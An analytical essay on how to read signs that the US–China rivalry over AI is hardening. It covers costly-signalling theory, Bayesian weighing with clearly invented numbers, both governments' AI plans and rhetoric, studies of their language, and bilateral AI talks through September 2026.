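# Observable signals of hardening United States–China rivalry over AI

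## What counts as a sign that the rivalry is hardening

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the technology as a source of economic growth and military strength. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) write that a country well ahead of the rest might gain new weapons and the ability to carry out devastating cyberattacks and influence operations abroad. Some writers expect that such a country could also gain lasting power to impose its will on every other state. Patell and Guest think this may well be impossible, but a government that believes a rival is close to it might consider preventive war or rush to release its own systems with less care. Both countries have an interest in avoiding that. They also share an interest in preventing accidents with powerful AI systems and misuse by criminals or terrorists, since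 either could do harm across borders. In a military crisis, each side would need a quick way to explain what it was doing. A 2023 brief on AI from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Washington benefited from the direct line to Moscow it set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Rivalry begins when each government treats the other's progress as a danger to itself and plans accordingly. The United States and China reached that point in AI some years ago, so more evidence that they are rivals adds little. The rivalry hardens when a change makes future cooperation more difficult or less likely. Ordinary competition need not do this. The two governments can still talk about accidents after a Chinese laboratory releases a stronger model or an American chipmaker cuts its prices. A new subsidy for data centres likewise increases competition but leaves cooperation about as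 easy as it was. By contrast, a rule forbidding safety researchers in the two countries to exchange test results would harden the rivalry, even if it affected only a few dozen people.

Outsiders have to infer hardening from signals, because much of it consists of plans and expectations inside the two governments. A signal is a publicly observable act or statement that changes a reasonable estimate of whether the rivalry is hardening. Much official talk is not a signal, because anyone who follows the subject would have expected to hear it whether or not the rivalry was hardening.

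### Talk, indices and costs

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis separated two kinds of evidence about a government's intentions. As Jack Snyder summarises it in *Robert Jervis* (2000), the first is statements of intention, which a dishonest government can make as easily as an honest one. The second is what Jervis called indices, behaviour too burdensome, or too integral to a government's make-up, to fake. Jervis used the word "signal" only for the statements, but the definition above also includes indices. A minister's speech in favour of dialogue is a statement of the first kind. Ten years of heavy spending on domestic replacements for the other side's chips is closer to an index, since few governments would keep that up for show.

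Observers still need a theory to connect an index with future behaviour. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of social unrest, which is a warning only to observers who think troubled governments start foreign quarrels to distract their citizens.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can sink costs, by spending up front on something like a troop mobilisation, or they can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, probably because a leader who would be punished for backing down is less likely to do so when challenged. Fearon acknowledged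 that the absence of bluffing in the model is puzzling, since real leaders do sometimes bluff.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. The AI examples in the table come from CSET.

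| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if the sender goes back on its word | A public promise to test models |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | Now, though later conduct can recover some of it | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

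Real measures usually combine these kinds of cost. An export control is a legal rule that forbids or licenses the supply of goods, software or services to foreign users. It costs the country's own sellers revenue for as long as it lasts, and the officials who defended it in public will lose political support if they drop it. The size of the cost also matters. In Quek's experiments, for three of the four kinds, a low-cost signal was no more believable than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs helped even when small.

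A costly signal is one that a government with different intentions would be unlikely to send, because sending it or going back on it would harm that government. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that an honest government loses nothing by making a pure tied-hands commitment, since it never intends to break its word. Scholars disagree about how well a one-party state can make such commitments. The usual view is that democracies are better at it, but *Autocratic Audience Costs* argues that leaders of non-democracies can also face punishment at home for backing down, which would let Beijing tie its hands too.

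Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder to convey than resolve. A rising state has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behaviour is little evidence of its intentions. Friendly acts such as arms reductions leave even a well-meaning government more vulnerable. And publics rarely punish a leader for breaking a conciliatory promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest argue that AI makes this worse, because the technology might shift power so far that what a state gives up today to show good faith comes to look trivial, and because the leaders who gave an assurance may be gone by the time it matters. A shortage of credible reassurance is therefore weaker evidence of bad intentions than it first appears.

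Yoder notes that a government that wants concessions has an incentive to exaggerate how far apart the two sides are. A threat made in the weeks before a leaders' meeting, such as those in Beijing in May 2026 and at the White House in September (CSIS, *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits*, 2026), may therefore be a bargaining tactic, which makes it weaker evidence that the rivalry is hardening.

### Weighing a signal

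A government might recall its diplomats because it plans hostilities or because it hopes to prevent them, as the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) observes, so a recall is an ambiguous sign. Richards Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a standard text for intelligence analysts, makes the same point with the example of a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but gives a doctor very little evidence of which illness it is. The value of a signal therefore depends on how probable it is if the rivalry is hardening, compared with how probable it is if the rivalry is not.

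The weight of a sign depends heavily on how often it would appear even if the rivalry were not hardening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 30% estimate that the rivalry is hardening. Out of 1,000 situations like the present one, 300 would then involve hardening and 700 would not. If a senior official gives an angry speech in 90% of the hardening cases and 70% of the others, that makes 270 and 490 cases with a speech. Hardening is present in 270 of those 760 cases, so seeing a speech raises the estimate from 30% to about 36%.

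Suppose instead that one government closes a working channel for reporting AI accidents, with no crisis to explain it. This happens in 30% of the hardening cases and 3% of the others, or 90 and 21 cases, so the chance that the rivalry is hardening is 90 out of 111, or about 81%. Even if the rivalry was hardening, the closure was much less likely than the speech, but it is far stronger evidence because it was ten times as likely with hardening as without.

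The general rule is short when put in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the signal = odds before × (probability of the signal if hardening ÷ probability of the signal if not)

The absence of an expected signal is also evidence. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts to ask what they should be seeing if a hypothesis were true, and to note when it is missing. The same invented numbers give a result that surprises many people.

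| Signal (invented numbers) | Probability if hardening | Probability if not | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry speech | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% | 13% |
| Closed channel | 0.3 | 0.03 | 81% | 24% |

An angry speech is weak evidence that the rivalry is hardening, but the absence of one when it would be expected is strong evidence that the rivalry is not hardening. The closing of a communication channel is strong evidence of hardening, while a channel staying open is only weak evidence against it.

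Such probabilities are judgements, since nobody has a reliable table of them for US–China relations. The National Research Council cites evidence that foreign policy specialists predict political events little better than well-informed lay people, and it advises varying the assumptions to see what changes. If a channel closed in 10% of the cases without hardening, rather than 3%, the estimate would rise only to 56%. Small errors about how often a dramatic act happens for mundane reasons make a large difference to the estimate, and commentary on such acts tends to leave that frequency out.

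### What can be undone, and what lasts

Two measures can be equally hostile when they are introduced but have very different consequences five years later. It helps to ask who can undo each measure, how quickly they could do it, what they would have to give up, and which effects would remain afterwards.

A measure is reversible if an identifiable authority can undo it quickly and without unacceptable consequences, and if most of its effects then disappear. Its legal form, whether a statute or an official's order, largely determines who can undo it and how quickly. Whether the effects disappear is the easiest condition to forget. If a minister stops sales of a certain chip by letter, the same minister can restart them by letter within a week, perhaps without objection at home. But if the foreign buyers have spent two years rewriting their software for a chip made in their own country and do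 not come back, most of the order's effect is permanent.

A measure that is hard to reverse is better evidence of a settled policy, because a government that only wanted leverage would normally choose something it could trade away later. This evidence is imperfect, since legislators and officials also make measures hard to undo because they act in haste or want to bind their successors.

The same questions apply to friendly measures. The US–China trade truce of October 2025 suspended tariffs and export restrictions for fixed periods. In September 2026, Gupta (2026) pointed out in *Xi-Trump September Summit* that the truce would expire on 10 November unless the two governments acted. They have since extended it. Unlike a prohibition with no expiry date, an arrangement of this kind lapses unless governments decide to renew it.

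The outcome to worry about is a durable breakdown, meaning the loss of a working form of cooperation for at least five years. Committees that existed only on paper don't count as working cooperation. The five-year threshold is a convention, and four or seven years would be just as defensible. But five years is longer than one American presidential term and as long as the usual interval between Chinese Communist Party congresses, so a gap of that length is hard to attribute to a single leader's temper or a single bad year. The threshold also delays recognition of a breakdown. In December 2026, no cooperation that ended after December 2021 can yet qualify, even if it seems unlikely to resume.

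### Three common errors

On 5 August 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry tightened export controls on drones and their components, blacklisted an American testing laboratory, and put six US entities on its countermeasures list. It also stopped using US agencies for certain factory inspections and opened a national security investigation into imported office equipment containing foreign software. Gupta, who writes for a Washington institute that studies US–China relations, treats these five actions as one reply to American measures taken in June and July. They share a date, a ministry and a motive, so an observer who knows of one signal learns little from the other four.

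Counting one decision several times can badly distort an estimate. In the earlier example of the angry speech, with its invented probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, counting the speech once raises the estimate from 30% to 36%. An observer who reads about it in five newspapers and counts each report as a separate event will reach 60%. On 6 August, China's internet regulator opened a review of products from the American security firm Palo Alto Networks. That move came from a different agency, so it deserves a little more weight, but the timing suggests that it was not wholly independent.

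The second error is to notice only bad news. Johnson and Tierney (2018), in *Bad World*, describe a general bias in international politics in which decision-makers exaggerate threats and remember past failures more readily than successes. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, found a similar bias. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as real evidence of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as real evidence of goodwill. One explanation, from Jervis (1968) in *Hypotheses on misperception*, is that people fit incoming information into the images they already hold.

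Anyone who recorded only China's retaliation in August 2026 would have missed frequent contact between the two countries that summer. Gupta lists meetings between senior officials from late July onwards, joint police work on fentanyl precursors and scam centres, and plans for a meeting on AI safety. It is fair to give good news somewhat less weight, because reassurance is hard to make credible. But an observer who dismisses all of it has stopped weighing evidence, since no event could then count as easing. Observers can also give good news too much weight. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 documents to examine how American leaders judged the Soviet Union and British leaders judged Nazi Germany. The cases fitted a theory in which leaders sometimes pass over costly signals in favour of vivid personal impressions, so a warm summit can be as misleading as an angry speech.

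The third error is to read a bureaucratic dispute as national intent. Before the September summit, the Chinese government was eager for a joint board on investment and the American side seemed divided, according to Gupta. Silence from Washington about the board could easily have meant that two departments were still arguing. Jervis, in Snyder's summary, identified a tendency to overestimate how far opponents intend the harm they cause and to underestimate how far they are reacting to one's own actions. Observers can make a similar mistake about companies. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

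An act that no leader planned can still harden a rivalry, because hardening depends on an act's effects. In the months before the summit, the US telecommunications regulator banned a series of Chinese products, including drones, routers and power inverters. Gupta reports that Beijing regarded these bans as pinpricks, too small to upset the truce. Enough of them could still make cooperation harder, even if nobody in Washington had decided that it should be. But a single ban is weak evidence of what the president will do next. A leader publicly defending a ban, and giving something up to keep it, would be much better evidence.

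## How official plans and speeches describe the contest

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one country wins and the other loses. The US government does this openly in its official plans. The Chinese government usually avoids it, at least in texts meant for foreign readers, although since 2017 it has wanted China to lead the world in AI. Such language is easy to write, so it is weak evidence of what either government intends. But plans also influence spending and rules, and officials in each country read and react to the other's plans.

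### Washington's plans

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The plan compares the contest to the space race and says the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards. It mentions China as an influence to counter in international bodies and as the source of AI models that a government testing centre should check for Communist Party talking points. Elsewhere it refers to "adversaries" and "rivals". The chapter on diplomacy is about recruiting allies and contains no proposal for talks with Beijing.

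Some rules followed the plan at once. The White House's *AI Action Plan* website lists orders of 23 July 2025 to promote AI exports, speed up permits for data centres and keep "woke AI" out of the federal government. But the plan was a poor guide to policy on chips. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* pointed out that the plan called for tighter export controls, yet at about the same time the administration let the American chipmaker Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

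The White House took a friendlier tone toward China in its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), dated November 2025. The section on Asia, headed "Win the Economic Future, Prevent Military Confrontation", still calls for the United States to win, but now mostly in economic terms. The strategy expresses hope for a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing". It also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States, although the same White House had set out four months earlier to achieve global dominance in AI. The strategy still calls for American technology and standards, above all in AI, to "drive the world forward". It lists AI among the fields that will decide the future of military power, and offers better trade terms and shared technology to countries that align their export controls with America's.

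A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) judged that this strategy was as likely to be forgotten as to be seen as foundational, partly because the White House had not consulted widely in drafting it. Chinese analysts seem to have reached a similar view. In China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, Sun says that the text clearly suggested less American attention to the Middle East, but that the war with Iran soon showed how little the text determined policy.

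By August 2026 the language had hardened again. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) warns that potential adversaries are trying to steal American intellectual property and emerging technologies. *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026) notes that the strategy's part on protecting research names China as a threat. A summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, also titled *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, lists among the strategy's aims leadership in AI "approaching artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people.

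The 2026 strategy calls for a ban on federal research funding that involves "high-risk" entities, including Chinese ones, according to ThePrint's *US' new science strategy tightens China-linked research ties at universities*. The Pentagon has also ordered 30 universities, including Harvard and MIT, to audit their partnerships linked to China. An audit takes time and may end collaborations that took years to build, so the order is much better evidence of hardening than the warning about theft.

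In September 2026, the month of the leaders' meeting at the White House, Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats these statements as part of an AI race narrative that has taken hold in America. They were also part of a domestic argument, in which Trump was playing down calls to slow AI development. The need to beat China is a convenient answer to such calls.

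### Beijing's plans

China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* describes the plan's goal as making China an AI superpower by 2030. Its main objectives include the "deep integration" of AI with the economy, society and national defence. The intended uses include military command and defence equipment, and one of the six key tasks is to integrate civilian and military work. Some analysts have noted that the plan, which many Americans later saw as a challenge, closely resembles two reports on AI that the White House published in 2016.

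Beijing's most outward-looking text is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released three days after the American plan of July 2025. Its thirteen recommendations cover subjects such as digital infrastructure for developing countries and common safety standards, and it names no other country. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* notes that the Chinese plan came from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai rather than directly from the government. Chinese ministries therefore have less reason to treat it as an instruction than American agencies have to follow a White House plan.

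Analysts have read these two documents in opposite ways. *Dueling Strategies* presents them as proof of a widening rift. *The AI Action Plans* finds that the two governments are converging, since both want to spread AI through their own economies, support exports and open models, and treat safety as a real but secondary concern. These readings are compatible, because the first relies mainly on tone and the second on policy. Convergence is not necessarily good news, because it means the two governments are trying to sell rival systems to the same foreign customers.

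Both sides have since built institutions around their positions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host. In a speech there, Xi presented China as the leader of a new global AI order, according to a Reuters headline they cite. The American counterpart, a supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica, had 24 signatories by June. These two bodies deserve more attention than the speeches that launched them, because a government can drop a slogan more easily than an organisation with members and a headquarters.

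The most important document inside China is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026 and which runs to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. Readers disagree about its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", and The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported that the draft promised to further refine AI regulations. But MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that some researchers noticed a new confidence. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials still thought in terms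 of catching up with the United States.

Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) counted far more references to AI than to integrated circuits in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, and found a whole chapter on computing power. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists modern industry and the "real economy" directly after the introductory chapters, which suggests that the drafters think of AI mainly as something for factories and services to use. They are more forceful about foreign technology, and promise "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and other core technologies. Janes reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for fighting with AI and autonomous systems.

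The money is harder to trace, but Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee in April, describes a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Robots and other physical uses of AI are a key target of the fund.

Beijing's global plan does not mention the United States. However, according to Modern Diplomacy's *U.S.–China Relations as Seen Through 2025 Security Documents* (2025), the Chinese government's 2025 national security paper presents American pressure as the greatest challenge to the country's peaceful development.

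### Studies of the language

A writer can find a quotation to support almost any view of these texts. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by collecting many documents and analysing them all with the same method.

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) covers more than 100,000 Chinese and American documents from 2001 to 2025. The researchers used Gemini, Google's language model, to classify how each side characterised the other, which gave them a daily measure for each country. American language turned adversarial in March 2018 and stayed that way, and Chinese language did the same in May 2019. In time-series models, earlier confrontational statements from Washington helped to forecast harsher Chinese language about the United States, but Chinese talk about the country's own nationalism, capabilities or interests did not.

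The study covers the whole US–China relationship, not AI in particular, and its data end before the summits and disputes of 2026. Its dates also depend on how accurately Gemini classified the documents, though a constant error rate would have little effect on them. As a hypothetical example, if Gemini missed 10% of hostile documents and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a rise in the true share of hostile documents from 10% to 30% would appear as a rise from 13.5% to 30.5%, on the same date.

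Errors that change over time are more serious. Chinese officials often criticise the United States without naming it, and a model may miss this criticism. Suppose that 30% of Chinese documents are hostile in every year, but officials switch from hints to open criticism. If the model misses 60% of the hints but only 10% of the open criticism, the measured share would nearly double, from 15.5% to 30.5%, even though officials had not become more hostile. Gemini was also trained on text about later disputes, so it may label an ambiguous text from 2016 as hostile. The best protection against both problems is to have human readers check samples from each year in both languages.

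Censorship makes the Chinese half of the collection harder to interpret. Published Chinese documents show what the party wanted people to read, so they are better evidence of policy than of what officials believed. Chinese language hardened 14 months after American language did, perhaps because Beijing became hostile later, or perhaps because propaganda officials kept the tone down while they still hoped for a trade deal.

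The finding that American statements predict Chinese reactions is the most interesting and the least secure. In March 2018 Trump ordered tariffs on Chinese goods, and in May 2019 trade talks broke down and Washington put the Chinese company Huawei on an export blacklist. Harsh statements often announce or defend measures like these. If Chinese officials were reacting to the tariffs, American statements would still predict the reaction without causing it. Differences in timing could also produce the pattern, since American officials tend to argue in public before a decision and Chinese officials tend to speak after one. Comparing harsh statements that no measure followed with measures that came without harsh statements would help separate the effects of the two.

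The negative finding may also be due to poor measurement. Random errors in measuring something make it look like a worse predictor than it is, so Chinese nationalism could seem unimportant if Gemini recognises it less reliably than American threats.

*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) examines 81 official documents on AI that the United States, China and the European Union published between 2016 and mid-2023. It looks for a setting, protagonists and a plot in each government's texts. In the American story, the United States is a challenged leader that must win the AI race, or at least not lose it, and China is the main threat. In the Chinese story, AI is a historic opportunity for national "rejuvenation", and the United States appears only implicitly, as the leading AI power that China must catch up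 with and finally surpass.

Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues also found that the potential for confrontation varies across the contest. It is greatest in competition over chips, data and computing infrastructure. It is lower in research and talent, partly because the countries depend on each other's research, and work on norms and standards mixes rivalry with selective cooperation. The researchers suggest all three powers want the status of an AI leader as well as the material benefits, which would help explain why governments compete even where they have little to gain economically.

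This method avoids the mistakes of an automatic classifier, but other readers might find different plots in the same texts. The choice of documents matters even more, because the collection ends two years before both action plans of July 2025 and includes only what governments chose to publish. The economic emphasis of the Chinese story may therefore partly reflect what Beijing withholds.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* documents worries that a reader of the national strategies alone would miss. The study covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, written mostly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The United States appears throughout as a benchmark, a model to copy and a source of anxiety. Hu Xiaofeng, of China's National Defence University, wrote of AI in warfare that "once we can't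 catch up, we may never catch up". A search for military titles was bound to find military worries, and these writers do not speak for the government.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter version of this claim, that the race began as a fiction and the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

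Chan, who wants the United States to keep its lead, gives much the same account of Chinese policy. He testified that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build AGI. Chinese companies concentrate on making models cheap to run, getting people to adopt them and building them into physical products. Many also let anyone download their models for free. A government probably wouldn't want its best laboratories to give their models away if it expected the first superintelligence to decide the world's future.

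At first sight, the spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. A United Nations panel cited by Tanner and colleagues estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

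These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because a country that wanted to race but couldn't would have similar numbers. Chan himself attributes the gap partly to American export controls and a shortage of capital.

There is also evidence for the opposite view. Chan reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, and he compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. The travel advice is the strongest evidence, because governments do not usually worry that a rival might exploit the makers of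 ordinary industrial software.

Much of the disagreement over whether China is racing comes from people defining the race differently. China's own plans clearly show that it is racing to reduce its dependence on American chips and to be a leading AI power by 2030. Public evidence up to late 2026 mostly suggests that building superintelligence first is not a goal of the Chinese government, though this is less clear for some companies. These goals could change faster than five-year plans do. A domestic chip industry would be just as useful for a race to superintelligence as for putting AI into factories, and Rendall and colleagues fear that Beijing may feel compelled to join such a race if Washington keeps insisting that one is under way.

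American policy doesn't fit neatly with the idea of a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips for China, which it would be unlikely to do if it were convinced that it was racing for survival.

### Whether the word "race" does harm

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that people used to see AI mainly as a source of growth and technical progress, but now increasingly see it in terms of strategic competition. Xiao adds that the language of a race has become a defining feature of how the United States and China talk. In the subtitle, Xiao proposes "reframing" relations between the two countries.

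Other writers argue that describing AI development as a race can do harm. Rendall and colleagues fear that this description could bring about a real race, which they expect would leave less time for work on keeping advanced AI under control, encourage secrecy and make joint safety research much harder. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) focuses on domestic policy, arguing that equating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

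The American record since then only partly fits this argument. According to Tanner and colleagues, an order that Trump signed in June 2026 rules out any compulsory licence for new models. But it also sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release, so security worries have led to some oversight even though they have also been used to argue against it.

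The history of China's 2017 plan is one test of whether American words provoke Chinese action. *The US Factor* finds that the Chinese defence community had minimal interest in military AI before 2015. In late 2014, the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, introduced the "Third Offset", a strategy that many Chinese strategists saw as an attempt to use AI to keep America's military advantage. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, then defeated top human players at the board game Go, and the White House published its AI reports in 2016. China released its national plan the following year.

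Official American statements clearly mattered in this sequence, which supports critics of race language. But AlphaGo was a technical achievement that would have alarmed Chinese officers whatever Washington said.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how American defence and technology circles then took up China's 2030 goal. In a sponsored magazine article, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described the contest as at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies.

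Others answer these critics that the language describes a real competition. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) dates a new era of competition to late 2022, when the Biden administration restricted chip exports in October and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. In January 2025, a DeepSeek model that rivalled the leading American ones undermined the belief that America was safely ahead. On this view, a government that stopped saying "race" would still face a capable competitor with military uses for the technology. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues give this view some support, since all three powers in their study regarded competition over AI as unavoidable.

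The reply is convincing about chips and military systems, but it is a weaker defence of the word "race", which implies a single finishing line and a loser who cannot recover. Two countries can compete over chips for decades without either being true. The word is probably most harmful in fields such as basic research, where Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found less potential for confrontation and a good deal of mutual dependence. If a university cuts its Chinese partnerships because the country is in a race, it loses cooperation that could have continued despite competition over chips.

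### Who the words are for

Most of these texts have several audiences, and the most immediate one is usually domestic. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the assumptions witnesses shared and finds that industry representatives often appealed to it. Executives who want fewer rules have an obvious reason to talk about China, so their testimony is poor evidence about Chinese plans and only modest evidence about American ones.

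Some of the talk about a race with China seems sincere. *The three main doctrines* quotes Axios journalists who had held background conversations with senior Biden officials. The officials also raised ethics and job losses, but every conversation came back to keeping China from winning in AI, and they were blunter about this than in public. If the race framing had been only for voters, they should have used it less in these conversations, though they were still speaking to reporters.

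In China the difference between audiences is wider and harder to observe. Foreign governments hear about inclusiveness and open cooperation, while military writers warn one another about falling permanently behind. In 2026, when summit language was warm, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, published an assessment of relations with Washington. According to War on the Rocks, the assessment treats the present calm as the result of struggle and as one stage in a longer competition. This is an outsider's interpretation of one institute's report, but the institute writes mainly for Chinese officials, so its report is better evidence of what they are hearing than ceremonial remarks at a summit.

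Since September 2026, the US government has used the term "super intelligence" for what others call AI. Such differences need not prevent practical work. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) argues that clashing national narratives hinder broad agreements on AI, and recommends looking for narrow technical subjects on which both countries need the same thing. Officials could then agree on something useful while each government kept its own narrative at home.

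Official statements are most informative when they are politically inconvenient for the speaker. A Chinese speech in favour of cooperation, given to delegates from developing countries, suits its audience and would probably have been the same whether or not the rivalry was hardening. An American president who told voters that AI was not a race would be giving up a useful argument against regulation, so Beijing would have some reason to believe the statement. The passage about mutual advantage in the 2025 security strategy was slightly informative in this way because it was milder than the AI plan of four months earlier, but the university audits of 2026 are a reason not to rely on it.

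## Government talks on AI since 2024

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Holding such talks with a rival is a little harder for a government than making a speech about it, because officials have to settle an agenda, choose a delegation and answer critics at home, and outsiders may notice if the meetings stop. The public record of Track I talks on AI between the United States and China is short: a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, an exchange during trade talks in New York in September 2026, and several conversations between presidents.

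### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a November 2023 summit in California that their governments should talk about AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, rather than its arms control department.

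MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the Americans sent technical experts to the meeting while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. If so, a different Chinese delegation might have rescued the talks. Asia Society finds fault with both sides. It says diplomats and White House generalists ran the channel, and neither government had an institution with both the skill to test advanced models and authority over them. On this account, Washington had as much to fix as Beijing.

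The two governments did not hold a second round of talks, but in Lima in November 2024 Biden and Xi each declared that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Diplomats had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A promise that both sides would have kept anyway reveals little about their intentions, but this one concerned one identifiable decision, and both governments put it on record.

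The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed in January 2025, because the Americans who had run it left and the State Department envoy's post was eliminated.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 revived the idea of government talks on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the new interest to April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences, but none were Chinese.

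After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington issued no matching statement at the time, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready.

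Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. That window closed in mid-July, but on 21 July Reuters was still reporting the dialogue as a plan, as Asia Times (2026) noted. The first exchange on public record came on 20 September, 18 weeks after the summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but has only one sentence about it, at the end of a report on trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

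### The two texts of September 2026

Each government published a list of results after Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list's passage on AI. The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

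| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
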